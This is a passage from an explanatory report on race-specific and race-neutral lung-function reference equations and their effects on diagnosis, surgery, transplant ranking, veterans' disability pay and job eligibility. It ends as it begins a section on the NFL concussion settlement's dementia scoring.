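A low ratio of FEV1 to FVC means air leaves the lungs slowly, as in asthma or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). Doctors call this obstruction. If the volumes are low but the ratio is normal, the lungs may be small or stiff, which doctors call restriction. Diseases that scar the lungs can cause restriction.

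A tall young man normally has much bigger lungs than a short old woman, so liters alone don't show whether a result is low. Software therefore compares the result with a reference equation, which gives the value expected of a healthy nonsmoker of the same age, height and sex. It reports the comparison in two ways:

percent of predicted = 100 × measured / predicted

z = (measured − predicted) / standard deviation among healthy people

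The actual calculation of z also corrects for some skew in the data. The lower limit of normal is the 5th percentile, or z = −1.645, so by definition one in twenty healthy people in the reference group falls below it. The ATS statement, *Race and Ethnicity in Pulmonary Function Test Interpretation* by Bhakta, Bime and colleagues (2023), describes this limit as a somewhat arbitrary convention. The cut-offs for high blood pressure, by contrast, are based on trials that showed who benefits from treatment.

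With race-specific values, the result also depends on the group to which the patient belongs. Lovinsky-Desir, in *ATS Statement on the Use of Race and Ethnicity*, gives the example of a 47-year-old woman, five feet five inches tall, with an FEV1 of 2.0 liters:

| Values used | Predicted FEV1 | Lower limit | Percent of predicted | z | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| African American | 2.53 L | 1.93 L | 79% | −1.46 | Normal |
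| White | 2.94 L | 2.31 L | 68% | −2.43 | Abnormal |

A doctor could easily overlook the role of race in this, because the devices applied the correction automatically, as Brown University's *Spirometry* (2013) describes.

### Four sets of values and one average

The practice dates to the nineteenth century, when Samuel Cartwright, a proslavery plantation physician, built a spirometer and claimed a 20% "deficiency" in Black people's lung function. Later researchers had better instruments and often better motives. Some regulators adopted race adjustments so that employers would not reject healthy Black applicants. But researchers kept sorting their measurements by race, and few measured poverty or air pollution as carefully.

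In 2012 the Global Lung Function Initiative (GLI), an international network of researchers, published GLI-2012, the reference values that became standard. The data came from 74,187 healthy nonsmokers aged 3 to 95, of whom 57,395 were White, 8,255 Southeast Asian, 4,992 Northeast Asian and 3,545 African American. Each group got its own equation. A fifth equation, called "Other", covered everyone else by averaging the four.

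The replacement, GLI-Global, came out in 2022 and uses the same data. In *A Race-neutral Approach to the Interpretation of Lung Function Measurements*, Bowerman, Bhakta and colleagues (2023) fitted a single equation with inverse-probability weights, which give the four groups equal influence by counting each person from a smaller group more heavily. An African American participant counts about sixteen times as much as a White one (57,395 / 3,545). The expected values are close to those for the "Other" category, but the normal range is wider.

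As in the kidney refit, the choice of weights is a value judgment. The developers could instead have counted every participant equally or matched the population of some country. If the average for the woman of 47 used only the White and African American values, equal weights would give her an expected FEV1 of about 2.74 liters, and her 2.0 liters would be 73% of predicted. Counting each participant equally would raise the expected value to 2.92 liters, because the majority were White, and her result would be 69%. Some disability scales and job rules have a cut-off at 70%, which lies between these two results.

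Bhakta and colleagues call the result a "race composite" because its construction still relies on racial categories. It is race-neutral only in that users don't have to enter a patient's race. Many populations are missing from it, and all of its data on Black people come from African Americans.

They also show what happens to hypothetical patients near fixed cut-offs. The "average" column in the table uses the older "Other" equation:

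| Decision | Cut-off | Black values | Average | White values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breathing support for muscle weakness | FVC below 50% | 57% | 53% | 49% |
| Referral for a lung transplant | FVC below 40% | 42% | 38% | 35% |
| Exercise test before lung cancer surgery | Expected FEV1 after surgery below 30% | 31% | 28% | 26% |

Under the average equation, a Black patient with this lung function now qualifies for the transplant referral and needs the exercise test, but still doesn't qualify for breathing support. A White patient with the same lung function no longer qualifies for breathing support.

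### Why the society changed its advice

The ATS held a workshop on the question in 2021, but the participants did not reach a consensus. After five new studies and further discussion, 30 of 33 participants recommended a race-neutral average.

One of their reasons was that race is a poor guide to biology. People define racial groups differently in different countries and decades, and genes vary more within these groups than between them. The participants also worried that race-specific values hide harm. Premature birth, childhood infections, secondhand smoke and air pollution all stunt the lungs, and Black Americans are more exposed to several of these. If their average lung function is lower as a result, a separate reference equation will classify the damage as normal.

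It is unclear how much of the difference social and economic factors explain. Bhakta and colleagues cite a systematic review in which these factors accounted for anywhere from 2% to 43% of the gap in FEV1 between Black and White people. The usual biological explanation is that Black people have, on average, longer legs and shorter trunks for their height, and so less room for lungs. Using American survey data, Bowerman and colleagues found that adding sitting height made the equations only slightly more precise.

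One of the three dissenters believed that ancestral climates had produced heritable differences in body proportions, and that not comparing patients with others of their own group would be harmful. Another worried about losing precision. The third agreed with dropping the race-specific equations but disliked GLI-Global because it had been developed using race.

The ATS concedes in its statement that the argument about damage also applies to GLI-Global. The participants behind the GLI-Global values were nonsmokers without known lung disease, but they had breathed polluted air and caught infections as children. Averaging the groups changes how much each group's damage affects what counts as normal.

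The statement acknowledges that it was written without consulting patients and that nobody had counted the people whose results lay near a cut-off. It nevertheless placed the burden of proof on anyone who wanted to keep using race. This is also a value judgment, since it could have required proof from those who wanted to change a test already in routine use.

### Counting the people who change category

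In 2024, a research team produced the missing count by applying both equations to 369,077 people: 290,136 from the UK Biobank, 42,751 American lung transplant candidates, and the rest from two rounds of a national health survey and a study of heart disease. The more recent survey round represents the US population, so the team used it to project national figures for the 249 million people aged 6 to 79 who can perform a good test.

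Switching to GLI-Global would change a finding of obstruction or of low volumes without obstruction for 12.5 million of them. Most of the changes concern low volumes without obstruction:

| Group | Change in findings | People |
|---|---|---|
| Black | +141% | 2.34 million more |
| Hispanic | −77% | 1.37 million fewer |
| White | −69% | 5.37 million fewer |
| Asian or other | −28% | 0.30 million fewer |

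Overall, the new equation removes far more of these findings than it adds. But findings of obstruction rise by about 2 million, mostly among White people, because the new equation raises the lower limit for the ratio of FEV1 to FVC for most groups. The switch would also change the severity grade of 2 million people with COPD and affect disability pay and job eligibility for many others.

These are projections, and many of the 12.5 million will never take a spirometry test. An abnormal result is also not a diagnosis, and doctors usually confirm it with scans or other tests.

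### Why equal accuracy does not settle the choice

The team also checked which equation better predicted symptoms, hospital stays, new lung disease and death. It used the C statistic. For death, for example, this is the probability that a randomly chosen person who died had a lower lung function score than a randomly chosen person who did not. A value of 1 means the score always ranks such pairs correctly, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

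The two equations predicted outcomes almost equally well. Both scored 0.620 for death from any cause within ten years. The new equation did slightly better on hospital admissions (0.584 against 0.573) and slightly worse on death within 45 days on the transplant waiting list (0.564 against 0.573). Across all outcomes, the differences ranged from −0.008 to 0.011.

The change affects 12.5 million people but makes little difference to accuracy as measured by the C statistic, because that statistic depends only on the order of the scores, while a diagnosis depends on a cut-off. Suppose four Black patients have z-scores of −1.9, −1.5, −1.2 and −0.5 with the old equation, and the new one lowers each by 0.6. They stay in the same order, so the C statistic among them can't change, but the number below the cut-off of −1.645 rises from one to three. If the patient originally at −1.5 is ill and the one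 originally at −1.2 is healthy, the new equation corrects one missed diagnosis and adds one false alarm.

The national data show the same pattern. At the lower limit of normal, GLI-Global produced more correct alarms and more false ones among Black participants, and fewer of both among Hispanic and White participants. Whether this is an improvement depends on how bad it is to miss a disease compared with ordering an unnecessary scan. The threshold for statins depends on the same judgment.

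### What happened in real patients

Hospital patients are more likely than the general public to have results near a cut-off, so the switch affects a larger share of them. *Global, Race-Neutral Reference Equations and Pulmonary Function Test Interpretation* reinterpreted the tests of 8,431 Black and White patients. The share of Black patients with restriction rose from 26.8% to 37.5%, while the share with obstruction hardly changed. *Adopting Global Lung Function Initiative Reference Equations Alters Pulmonary Function Testing Interpretation* found that at a safety-net hospital, which mainly serves poorer patients, 14.7% of Black patients' FEV1 results went from normal to abnormal and none went the other way. Among White patients, 10.0% went from abnormal to normal.

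Other teams have made the same comparison on a larger scale. *Application of Global Lung Function Initiative Global Spirometry* covers 109,447 tests from several centers. According to *Pediatric Pulmonology Year in Review 2024*, Forno (2024), in *Spirometry Interpretation After Implementation of Race-Neutral Reference Equations in Children*, examined how children's results change, using tests from 24,630 patients aged 6 to 21. Counting changed results can't show which equation is more accurate, and the direction of the changes follows from the arithmetic, though VUMC announced Forno's study under a headline about improved accuracy. To judge accuracy, researchers have to track what happens to patients or examine their lungs in some other way.

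Several studies have compared race-specific equations with a single equation for everybody, and most favor the single equation. Under race-specific equations, Black patients died sooner than White patients with the same percentage of predicted lung function. Survival at a given percentage was much more similar under the single equation, which came closer to meeting a standard from the COMPAS dispute, that a score should mean the same thing for both groups.

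Bhakta and colleagues point out a serious weakness in this evidence, which is that the better match between lung scores and survival could be a coincidence. Lung disease is not a major cause of the gap in life expectancy between Black and White Americans. Black Americans die younger for many other reasons, so almost any formula that lowered their lung scores would make the scores match survival better.

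Evidence from the lungs themselves is more convincing because it doesn't depend on causes of death unrelated to the lungs. Black and White people with the same percent of predicted FEV1 had more similar rates of emphysema, a form of lung damage, when the prediction came from a race-neutral equation. Among people who had smoked, the race-neutral percentage also matched symptoms and physical capacity better. These relationships are weak for individual patients.

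*Lung Function Trajectory Using Race-Specific vs Race-Neutral Global Lung Function Initiative Coefficients* used tests of 24,662 adults at Massachusetts General Hospital between 1997 and 2020 to follow patients over time. According to Epocrates' *Race-neutral equations enhance lung pathology detection in Black patients* (2025), GLI-Global moved 19.2% of Black patients from normal to abnormal. The FEV1 of these reclassified patients then declined about as fast as that of Black patients whom both equations classified as abnormal, which suggests that many of them did have lung disease. The pattern for FVC was less consistent. Everyone in the study had come to a hospital for a lung test, so the result may not apply to healthy people screened for a job. Vyas led the study and belongs, like Levy, to an ATS group that promotes the change, so replication by other researchers would be useful.

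### False alarms and missed disease

Critics object that the new equation will label healthy Black people as ill. If the lower limit for women like the one in the example were 2.12 liters, halfway between the two old limits, a rough calculation from Lovinsky-Desir's figures puts about 13% of healthy Black women and fewer than 2% of healthy White women below it, instead of 5% of each. GLI-Global's wider normal range should reduce both figures, but the imbalance remains because, as with the kidney equation, one value for everyone can't match two different averages.

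Defenders reply that the "healthy" people in the reference data may not all have been healthy. If some had undetected lung damage, part of the 13% would be correct findings. The Massachusetts General results support this, but they don't show how large that part is. Even a correct finding can be of little use. Doctors can't, for example, undo the effects of a premature birth on the lungs of a fifty-year-old, and the patient may go through scans and worry without benefiting.

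The opposite risk, for White and Hispanic patients, has received less attention although it affects more people. Some of the 6.7 million who would no longer be classed as having low lung volumes presumably have a disease. The ratio of FEV1 to FVC offers some protection because it varies little between groups, and the new equation identifies more obstruction in these patients. But the ratio doesn't detect restriction, so someone with early lung scarring could now get a normal report.

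For both groups, the ATS recommends caution with any result near the limit and more attention to symptoms, history and changes over time. Twenty-seven experts from an international task force agreed in September 2026 on ten factors that doctors should record when they assess lung function with spirometry (Europa Press, *Un consenso internacional fija los 10 factores que deben registrarse*, 2026).

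A more radical solution is to stop comparing patients with a group norm. Doctors could measure everyone's lung function in their early twenties and compare later tests with that baseline, although this would be expensive and wouldn't help today's older patients. Another option, FEV1Q, divides a patient's FEV1 by a fixed volume for each sex, close to the lowest FEV1 found in people with lung disease. It doesn't use race, age or height, and in several studies it predicted death and flare-ups of COPD better than the usual scores. But it can't show whether a result is unusual for a particular person, and researchers have tested it mainly in COPD and in populations that weren't very diverse.

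### Lung cancer surgery

Removing part of a lung may be the only chance of curing early lung cancer. Before operating, surgeons estimate how much lung function the patient will have left. GLI-Global lowers this estimate for Black patients. Vyas and Levy cite a study by Bonner and colleagues (2023) suggesting that surgeons may be less willing to offer these patients an operation once their results look worse.

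Guidelines don't recommend refusing these patients surgery. In the example in the table of cut-offs, a patient whose figure falls from 31% to 28% needs an exercise test, which measures more directly whether he can tolerate surgery. Some of the patients who no longer get an operation may avoid serious complications, if their lungs are weaker than the old values suggested. *Lung Function Trajectory* cites evidence that race-specific values are no better at predicting complications after surgery.

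Vyas and Levy argue that any fall in operations should be used to judge how well hospitals have explained the change to surgeons, not to judge GLI-Global. This is a reasonable defense of the equation, but it doesn't help a patient whose surgeon has misread the new number. The 30% cut-off also needs checking, because doctors chose it when they used other reference values and nobody has shown that it is still right with the new ones. The 2026 cholesterol guideline changed its equation and its threshold together, whereas the ATS changed the equation and asked others to reconsider their thresholds. In *Author Reply*, a response to a critic, Cooper and Stanojevic (2026) agree that lung specialists have to re-evaluate decisions based on thresholds. Stanojevic helped to create GLI-Global.

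Black patients may already be at a disadvantage on another test that surgeons use. It measures how well gas passes from the lungs into the blood, and most laboratories interpret it with reference values from White people only. GLI-Global doesn't cover this test.

A lower number helps patients who need a lung transplant, as it does those who need a kidney. The 2024 team recalculated the American lung waiting list of 2020, when the ranking still used FVC for some diseases. With GLI-Global, Black and Asian candidates would have moved up 21 places on average and waited about four days less. Hispanic and White candidates would have moved down four places and waited one day longer. The largest reduction in waiting time for any patient was under five weeks, much less than the median kidney credit of 1.7 years. The race-specific values may have done more harm earlier, by delaying referral to a transplant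 center.

### Getting the new values into the machines

Nobody has a reliable national figure for adoption. The best-known survey is *Current Practices and Preferences Regarding Race and Spirometry Interpretation* by Brems, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2026), which reached 231 lung specialists in early 2024 and got 66 responses, nearly all from academic hospitals. Of those who answered the question about equations, 54% said their laboratory used a race-neutral one, 30% said it used a race-specific one, and the rest didn't know. An earlier survey of 47 division directors found that 66% of their institutions had switched within six months. Academic hospitals tend to adopt new guidelines early, so the national share was probably lower in both years.

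The Department of Veterans Affairs had moved quickly on the kidney equation, but it paused this change after switching about 30% of its lung laboratories, citing a need for more evidence on cancer surgery and disability pay. In May 2026 Vyas and Levy reported that many health systems had still not changed and that some had rejected the recommendation.

Part of the delay is technical. A kidney laboratory can recalculate eGFR on its own computer, but the reference values for spirometry are usually in the device's software. Lovinsky-Desir warns that older devices need an update or replacement, and in March 2026 the physician Nicole Ramsey named outdated equipment as a barrier in ConsultantLive's *Race-Neutral Spirometry Gains Support*. Device software usually offers several equations, according to *Strategies for the Management of a Pulmonary Function Laboratory*. A laboratory that already has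 the 2012 set can therefore approximate GLI-Global by choosing "Other" for every patient. This is free and doesn't depend on the manufacturer, although "Other" has a narrower normal range, so somewhat more people will fall outside it.

Many doctors also don't fully understand the change. In the survey by Brems and colleagues, 64% wanted race-neutral equations, but only about half could say correctly how a Black and a White patient with the same measurements would compare under each type of equation. A doctor who doesn't know this may mistake a change of equation for a change in the patient. Spirometry has an advantage over eGFR here because the report also gives the result in liters, which a new equation doesn't alter. Doctors can compare a patient's results in liters before and after the switch, allowing for age.

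The ATS cannot require the change, but it is trying to speed up adoption with new resources for clinicians, announced in *ATS is On a Mission to Take Race Out of Lung Function*, and a course on putting the recommendation into practice. The 2024 federal anti-discrimination rule may add some pressure. Since May 2025 it has required health care providers to make "reasonable efforts" to find and reduce discrimination caused by their decision tools, and the government's guidance mentions race-based lung equations. In *Reform and Remedy for Imprecision and Inequity*, Khazanchi, Stanojevic and colleagues (2025) think that providers who still use these equations may be breaking the rule, though they are unsure how firmly the government will enforce it. Other federal rules, however, still require race-based values in certain programs for workers and veterans, so a laboratory that has switched may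 have to keep the old equation for some patients.

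## Disability pay and job rules tied to the old lung values

Employers, insurers, courts and government agencies decide how much compensation a worker with damaged lungs receives, and many of their rules still depend on the old race-specific lung values. A laboratory can therefore stop using those values without changing the worker's compensation.

### The Baltimore asbestos case

In the 1990s, workers in Baltimore sued the manufacturer Owens Corning over lung damage from asbestos. The company argued that Black workers at its plant could not join the class action because they did not meet the criteria for impairment in Black people. A White colleague with the same measurements could have met the criteria for White people.

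Khazanchi and colleagues write that the company's lawyers relied on guidelines from the ATS and the American Medical Association (AMA), and called on leading lung specialists to show that race-specific standards were mainstream medicine, which they were. But in March 1999 Judge Joseph Kaplan overruled his own earlier guidance and refused to apply race-specific limits. He sided with social scientists and clinicians who objected to treating race as a biological variable.

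Thousands of other asbestos cases were pending in the Baltimore area alone. The ruling didn't change the medical guidelines, though, and the ATS didn't recommend a race-neutral equation until almost 25 years later.

### How race entered the compensation tables

A disability program has to determine how much work a person can still do. By the middle of the twentieth century, the US Social Security Administration considered exercise tests the best way to do this, but it could not run thousands of them, so it estimated exercise capacity from FEV1. These estimates could differ from measured capacity by as much as 150%, and many applicants could exercise as hard as people with jobs.

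In 1965 the AMA published its first guide to rating lung impairment, which later became part of its *Guides to the Evaluation of Permanent Impairment*. Doctors graded partial impairment by comparing a worker's FEV1 and FVC with the average for people of the same age, height and sex, and also considered breathlessness, chest X-rays and blood oxygen. The AMA offered no evidence that the percentages matched people's ability to work. In 1984 the second edition of the *Guides* added a fixed percentage adjustment for Black people, and the ATS recommended a similar adjustment two years later.

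Rossiter and Weill's 1974 study of 244 men who had worked with asbestos but had no symptoms did much to promote adjusting lung values for race. It found that healthy Black men had lower average lung function than healthy White men, but that both groups needed the same breathing capacity to reach a given level of exercise. The exercise finding is more relevant to disability benefits, because carrying a load upstairs takes about as much air whatever the person's race. Social Security's tables for total disability use a single standard for everyone, so the new equations hardly affect them.

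The argument for the adjustment is stronger if compensation is supposed to pay for what a job took away, regardless of what the worker can still do. If Black men have smaller lungs on average before any exposure to asbestos, comparing them with the general average could make an employer pay for a difference that already existed. But a group average can't show how large one man's lungs were when he was hired. A breathing test on his first day would provide a baseline, and nobody would need to know his race to interpret any later change.

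The adjustment also depended on how a clinic recorded race. Harvard Public Health's *Researchers tried to fix a racist lung test. It got complicated* includes an account of one disability assessment from Aaron Baugh, a lung specialist in San Francisco. The software listed the worker as Black and rated his lungs as normal despite his severe symptoms. When the worker mentioned that one of his parents was White, staff changed his recorded race, and the same test results then indicated significant disability.

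### A new chapter and old laws

More than 40 states and several countries require doctors to use the AMA *Guides* when they rate permanent impairment, according to the AMA. Khazanchi and colleagues found only four states (Florida, Minnesota, New York and Wisconsin) with their own lung rating system that explicitly overrides the *Guides*. Eleven others have no specific lung schedule, but their laws or courts support considering an AMA rating.

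A doctor who thinks a rating is wrong has limited ability to correct it. The *Guides* make breathing tests the main factor in choosing an impairment class, ahead of the patient's history and physical examination. In ordinary care, a doctor can weigh a borderline result against a scan or the patient's symptoms, but the administrator who sets the payment may look only at the class.

In July 2024, the AMA's editorial panel adopted a correction proposed by Khazanchi, Stanojevic and Bhakta. The revised pulmonary chapter would recommend current ATS standards, including GLI-Global, explain why race-based interpretation should end, and warn that fingertip oxygen meters are less reliable on darker skin. The AMA published a revised chapter on December 2, 2025, for subscribers to its digital edition. Given what the panel had approved, the chapter very probably recommends GLI-Global, but the public summary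 doesn't confirm this. It mentions "current practices and standards" but not race.

The new chapter belongs to the sixth edition, but many states have laws that name the fifth, fourth or revised third. Publishing the chapter doesn't change those laws, so the old values remain part of the legal standard until the state changes its rule. A doctor who used GLI-Global there could give an employer's insurer grounds to contest the rating. Even in states that use the sixth edition, the AMA tells doctors to check whether the 2025 version applies.

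Legislatures have a reason to name a specific edition of the AMA guides, because if a law adopted whatever the AMA published next, a private association could change what employers owe. But naming an edition also keeps that edition's mistakes in the law, and each state has to remove them separately.

Race-specific standards helped Owens Corning resist claims from Black workers, but dropping them everywhere would not necessarily cost employers money overall. The 2024 team that counted reclassifications projected that GLI-Global would change the AMA impairment class of 8.16 million adults who had worked with dust or fumes. About 2.68 million would move to a more severe class and 5.49 million to a less severe one, mainly because there are more White workers. Most of these people will never file a claim, so the figures don't predict payments.

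A federal program for people made ill by work on nuclear weapons pays $2,500 for each percentage point of impairment, up to $250,000. A ten-point difference in a person's rating can therefore change their payment by $25,000.

### A veteran's rating, worked through

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) pays monthly compensation for illnesses and injuries connected with military service. For many lung conditions, its rating depends on these bands. The last column adds up the payment steps that the 2024 team used, at 2023 rates:

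| VA rating | FEV1, percent of predicted | Or FEV1/FVC | Basic payment per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 71–80 | 0.71–0.80 | About $2,000 |
| 30% | 56–70 | 0.56–0.70 | About $6,100 |
| 60% | 40–55 | 0.40–0.55 | About $15,800 |
| 100% | Below 40 | Below 0.40 | About $43,400 |

Suppose a Black veteran has a measured FEV1 of 2.45 liters and a ratio of 0.79. For a man of his age and height, the old values for Black people predict 3.40 liters, the old values for White people 3.95 and the race-neutral values 3.70. (These predictions are invented, but the differences between them are realistic.) The table shows his rating, that of a White veteran with the same lungs, and what happens to two men with somewhat better lungs and the same ratio:

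| Measured FEV1 | Black veteran, old values | White veteran, old values | Either veteran, race-neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.45 L | 72%, rated 10% | 62%, rated 30% | 66%, rated 30% |
| 2.70 L | 79%, rated 10% | 68%, rated 30% | 73%, rated 10% |

The race-neutral values give the two veterans the same rating when their lung measurements are the same, but the effect on pay depends on the measurement. At 2.45 liters, the Black veteran moves from a 10% to a 30% rating and gains about $4,110 a year, while the White veteran keeps his 30%. At 2.70 liters, the Black veteran stays at 10%, while the White veteran falls from 30% to 10% and loses about $4,110 a year.

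Some people near a cut-off would be unaffected, because the FEV1/FVC band uses the measured ratio without a reference value. If these men had a ratio of 0.65, all four would get at least 30% under any equation.

### The disputed billions

The 2024 team projected that switching to GLI-Global would change the annual payments of 413,000 veterans by a total of $1.94 billion. About $1.38 billion of this would be increases and $0.57 billion cuts, so the VA's spending would rise by roughly $0.8 billion a year.

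About 216,000 Black veterans would gain a total of $1.10 billion. Most would gain $1,991 or $4,110 a year, but 19% would gain $9,740 and 3% would gain $27,600. About 150,000 White veterans would lose a total of $0.52 billion. More than two-thirds would lose $4,110 each, and the rest $1,991. Estimates for Hispanic, Asian and other veterans were too uncertain to show whether these groups would gain or lose overall.

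Madhusoodanan reports in *How to cover the new race-free lung function calculator* that the VA questioned the estimate and expected a smaller effect. The study's figures support the VA. The team projected a 17.1% increase for Black veterans and a 1.15% decrease for White veterans. If those percentages correspond to $1.10 billion and $0.52 billion, the model's baseline must have included about $52 billion a year in lung disability payments to the two groups. That is around half of everything the VA spends on disability compensation, although lung conditions make up less than 5% of service-connected disabilities.

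The likely reason is that the team applied the bands to veterans in a national health survey, whether or not the VA had accepted that their service had caused a lung condition. Without that requirement, the bands include many healthy people. Among the middle-aged British adults in the team's data, about three-quarters had an FEV1/FVC ratio of 0.80 or lower, which would be enough for a 10% rating. The projected billions are therefore probably much too high, though the projection still shows which veterans would tend to gain or lose.

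VA researchers made a separate estimate from the records of 44,892 veterans with COPD at 21 facilities. In *The Impact of Changing Race-Specific Equations for Lung Function Tests among Veterans*, Spece, Hee Wai and colleagues (2024) calculated that some Black veterans could gain $398 a month and some Asian veterans $540, while White veterans could lose $589. That loss is about $7,070 a year, well above the largest loss for any White veteran in the national projection. People with diagnosed COPD have worse lungs than the general public, so more of them are in the higher bands, where each step changes the payment by more. Fewer veterans may lose money than the national figures suggest, but their losses could be larger.

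### The VA's pause

The VA was slower to change its lung equation than its kidney equation. List, Palevsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliminating Algorithmic Racial Bias in Clinical Decision Support Algorithms*, explain that the VA's national lung program wanted to analyze its own data and hold focus groups with veterans first. It worried that the new equation might create new disparities. Meanwhile, medical centers could decide for themselves whether to switch.

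The Jesse Brown VA hospital in Chicago dropped race-specific lung values on August 1, 2022, eight months before the ATS recommended doing so. Its staff then persuaded the regional network to approve the change, and six of the network's eight facilities adopted it, according to Sporn, Conner and colleagues (2024) in *The Time for Race-Neutral Pulmonary Function Norms is Now*.

The VA paused the national rollout in January 2024. David Au, a VA lung specialist and one of Spece's co-authors, told Harvard Public Health that the main concern was lung cancer surgery, because the VA had worked for years to give Black veterans equal access to treatment. Spece and colleagues estimated that the number of Black veterans whose lung function met the usual threshold for surgery would fall by 11.1%, while the number of White veterans meeting it would rise by 8.1%.

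Sporn and colleagues, who work at Jesse Brown, criticized the national office for holding back. They acknowledged the risks to Black cancer patients and to White veterans' benefits, but thought the VA should respond with better ways to assess surgical risk and disability rather than keep the old values. The VA's caution was reasonable for surgery, where a misread number can keep a patient from being cured. It is harder to defend for disability pay, because the VA could have changed the equation for disability ratings and let surgeons use both sets of values while it studied the question.

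Au hoped to complete the review in 2025, but it is unclear whether the rollout has resumed. That July, Khazanchi and colleagues still listed the VA among the agencies whose regulations require race-based equations in certain programs. As long as some VA laboratories use GLI-Global and others don't, a veteran's percent of predicted can depend on which hospital does the test. Many Black veterans live below the poverty line, according to *Money and Misdiagnosis*, a podcast episode from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and a difference of $4,110 a year is substantial for them.

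### When a lower number costs someone a job

The Black veteran with an FEV1 of 2.45 liters may also want to be a firefighter. The national standard for firefighters' health, as the 2024 team applied it, disqualifies anyone whose FEV1 or FVC is below 70% of predicted. The limit is 80% if the FEV1/FVC ratio is below 0.75, and 90% for people who have had asthma. He can pass at 72%, but the change that raises his disability pay lowers his result to 66%, which would exclude him from the job even though his lungs are the same.

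The team projected that 754,000 Black adults nationwide could become ineligible for firefighting and 1.27 million White adults could become newly eligible. The projection covers all working-age adults exposed to dust or fumes, most of whom have no plans to become firefighters, so these figures don't represent jobs lost or gained. The United States has about a million active firefighters. The relative change is more useful, with disqualifications nearly doubling among Black adults and falling by about a quarter among White adults.

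Whether this protects Black applicants or discriminates against them depends on whether a person at 66% can do the work safely. A percentage of a population average is a poor measure of that. The fire service could instead test whether applicants can climb stairs in full gear while breathing through a mask, and the choice of reference equation would then matter much less.

The effect on soldiers may be smaller. *Effects from using a race-neutral prediction equation for interpreting spirometry* (Holley, Oweis and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,632 American service members who had breathing tests before deployment. With the race-neutral equation, abnormal results became more common among Black service members and less common among White and Hispanic ones. Under current rules, the military would have referred only 155 of them for a test. Among those 155, the share with an abnormal result rose from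 9.8% to 11.6%, or by about three people. An abnormal result doesn't automatically keep a soldier at home, so even fewer might miss a deployment.

Workplace safety rules add another complication because employers use breathing tests to select and monitor workers. Khazanchi and colleagues report that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplace safety, and the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), a federal research agency, require race-based values in certain programs. One example is OSHA's standard for cotton dust, which can cause lasting lung disease in textile workers.

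In hiring, the old lung values can help a healthy Black applicant whose lungs are smaller than the general average. After he is hired, they can work against him, because his lung function must fall further before a test counts as abnormal. Comparing each worker with his own earlier results would avoid this.

In July 2025 OSHA proposed revising its cotton dust standard, but the summary in OSHA's *Deregulatory Rulemaking* covers only the types of respirator that workers may use, not lung values.

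### Paying people back

Khazanchi and colleagues want doctors, medical societies and government agencies to encourage people whom the old values disadvantaged to have their impairment rated again, and they cite the kidney waiting-time credit as a model. Re-rating would be easier in one respect, because transplant programs had to search for blood tests from other hospitals, while anyone with a lung rating based on spirometry has already taken the test. If the claim file still has the result in liters and the person's age, height and sex, an agency can recalculate the percentage in seconds.

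An agency can also repay lost benefits more fully than a transplant network can make up for lost time. If the veteran with 2.45 liters was rated 10% for ten years when he should have been rated 30%, he is owed about $41,100 at 2023 rates.

But encouragement is weaker than the OPTN's requirement that hospitals search their records and tell patients the result. A worker who has to request a new rating must first learn that the old one used race. No single body controls workers' compensation, and many claims end in settlements that a worker may be unable to reopen. Recalculating ratings also misses people who never applied because a doctor had told them their lungs were normal. The VA can best do a full search, since it sets the ratings, pays the benefits and keeps the files.

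### People whose payments would fall

Some White veterans and workers would get less money under the new equation. David Jones, a Harvard professor who helped start the debate over race in medical formulas, told Harvard Public Health that their higher payments had not necessarily been just. Khazanchi and colleagues want doctors to explain that the old ratings were no more correct than the new ones.

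The same argument applies to veterans whose ratings would fall. The two equations predict illness and death about equally well, so a change of equation is not evidence that a particular man is healthier than his rating implied. The White veteran with 2.70 liters is as breathless after the change as he was before it, and he may have taken out a mortgage counting on his payments. Those are good reasons not to cut the payments abruptly.

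Khazanchi and colleagues suggest phasing in the change, with agencies accepting race-specific equations for a limited time. This would give people with open claims time to adjust, but it could let an insurer keep using the lower rating for a Black worker. It would be fairer to calculate both ratings during the transition and base payment on the higher one.

Another option is to let current recipients keep their benefits and use the new equation only for new claims and increases. Federal law already protects veterans in a similar way. When the VA changes its rating schedule, it can't lower an existing rating unless the veteran's condition has improved. It is less clear whether this protection applies when a laboratory changes its reference equation but the schedule stays the same, so the VA would need to settle this before reexamining anyone.

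Compensation, unlike a kidney, doesn't have to come from another patient. If the 2024 projection were right, protecting every veteran who stood to lose compensation would cost about $570 million in the first year. The true cost is probably much lower, and it would fall as recipients died. But this protection would preserve part of the old inequality, because the White veteran with 2.70 liters would keep his 30% rating while a Black veteran with the same measurement would stay at 10%. The VA could give both men 30%, at extra cost, or accept the difference for as long as the current recipients live.

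Political pressure also favors protecting existing payments. In February 2026 the VA introduced a rule that would have based disability ratings on how well veterans responded to treatment. Veterans' groups and Democrats in Congress condemned it, and the department stopped enforcing it within 48 hours, Good Morning America reported. The rule did not involve race or reference values, but a new lung equation that cut payments could meet the same reaction. That might also delay the increases for Black veterans.

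Part of the problem is the rating bands. A veteran whose FEV1 rises from 70% to 71% of predicted can lose $4,110 a year, while one who falls from 70% to 56% gets nothing extra. Khazanchi and colleagues suggest treating lung function as a continuous scale, so that a small change in the percentage would have a small effect on the rating. They also want ratings to give more weight to how a person functions, whether they need oxygen and how often their disease flares up. An internal AMA committee published similar criticisms of the *Guides* in 2000, and the AMA disbanded the committee before the next edition.

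## Rescoring dementia claims in the NFL concussion settlement

Recalculating old lung ratings from stored test results is still a proposal, but the administrator of a court settlement has done this with dementia tests. In 2022 it rescored the tests of 646 Black retired National Football League (NFL) players without using race, and nearly half became eligible for money or medical care.

### What the league agreed to pay for

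Retired players began suing the NFL in 2011, accusing it of hiding what it knew about repeated head injuries. Judge Anita Brody of the federal court in Philadelphia rejected a first settlement because it capped the league's total payments, then approved an uncapped one in 2015. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Timely medical reports remain a challenge for NFL's concussion settlement program* (2025), the 65-year program pays between $25,000 and $5 million to players with dementia or certain other brain diseases. The program covers only men who retired before July 2014. The league admitted no wrongdoing.

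Dementia has been the most disputed diagnosis because it depends heavily on test scores. The settlement provides cash awards for early dementia (Level 1.5) and moderate dementia (Level 2), but only further monitoring and treatment for milder impairment (Level 1).

The settlement is meant to pay for decline, but it had no test from before a player's career to compare with his results. It used the average of a reference group instead. Henry and Davenport, in *Brief in Support of Motion for Relief Under Article XXVII*, explain how this works. A doctor converts each raw test score into a T-score:

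T = 50 + 10 × (player's score − group average) / group standard deviation

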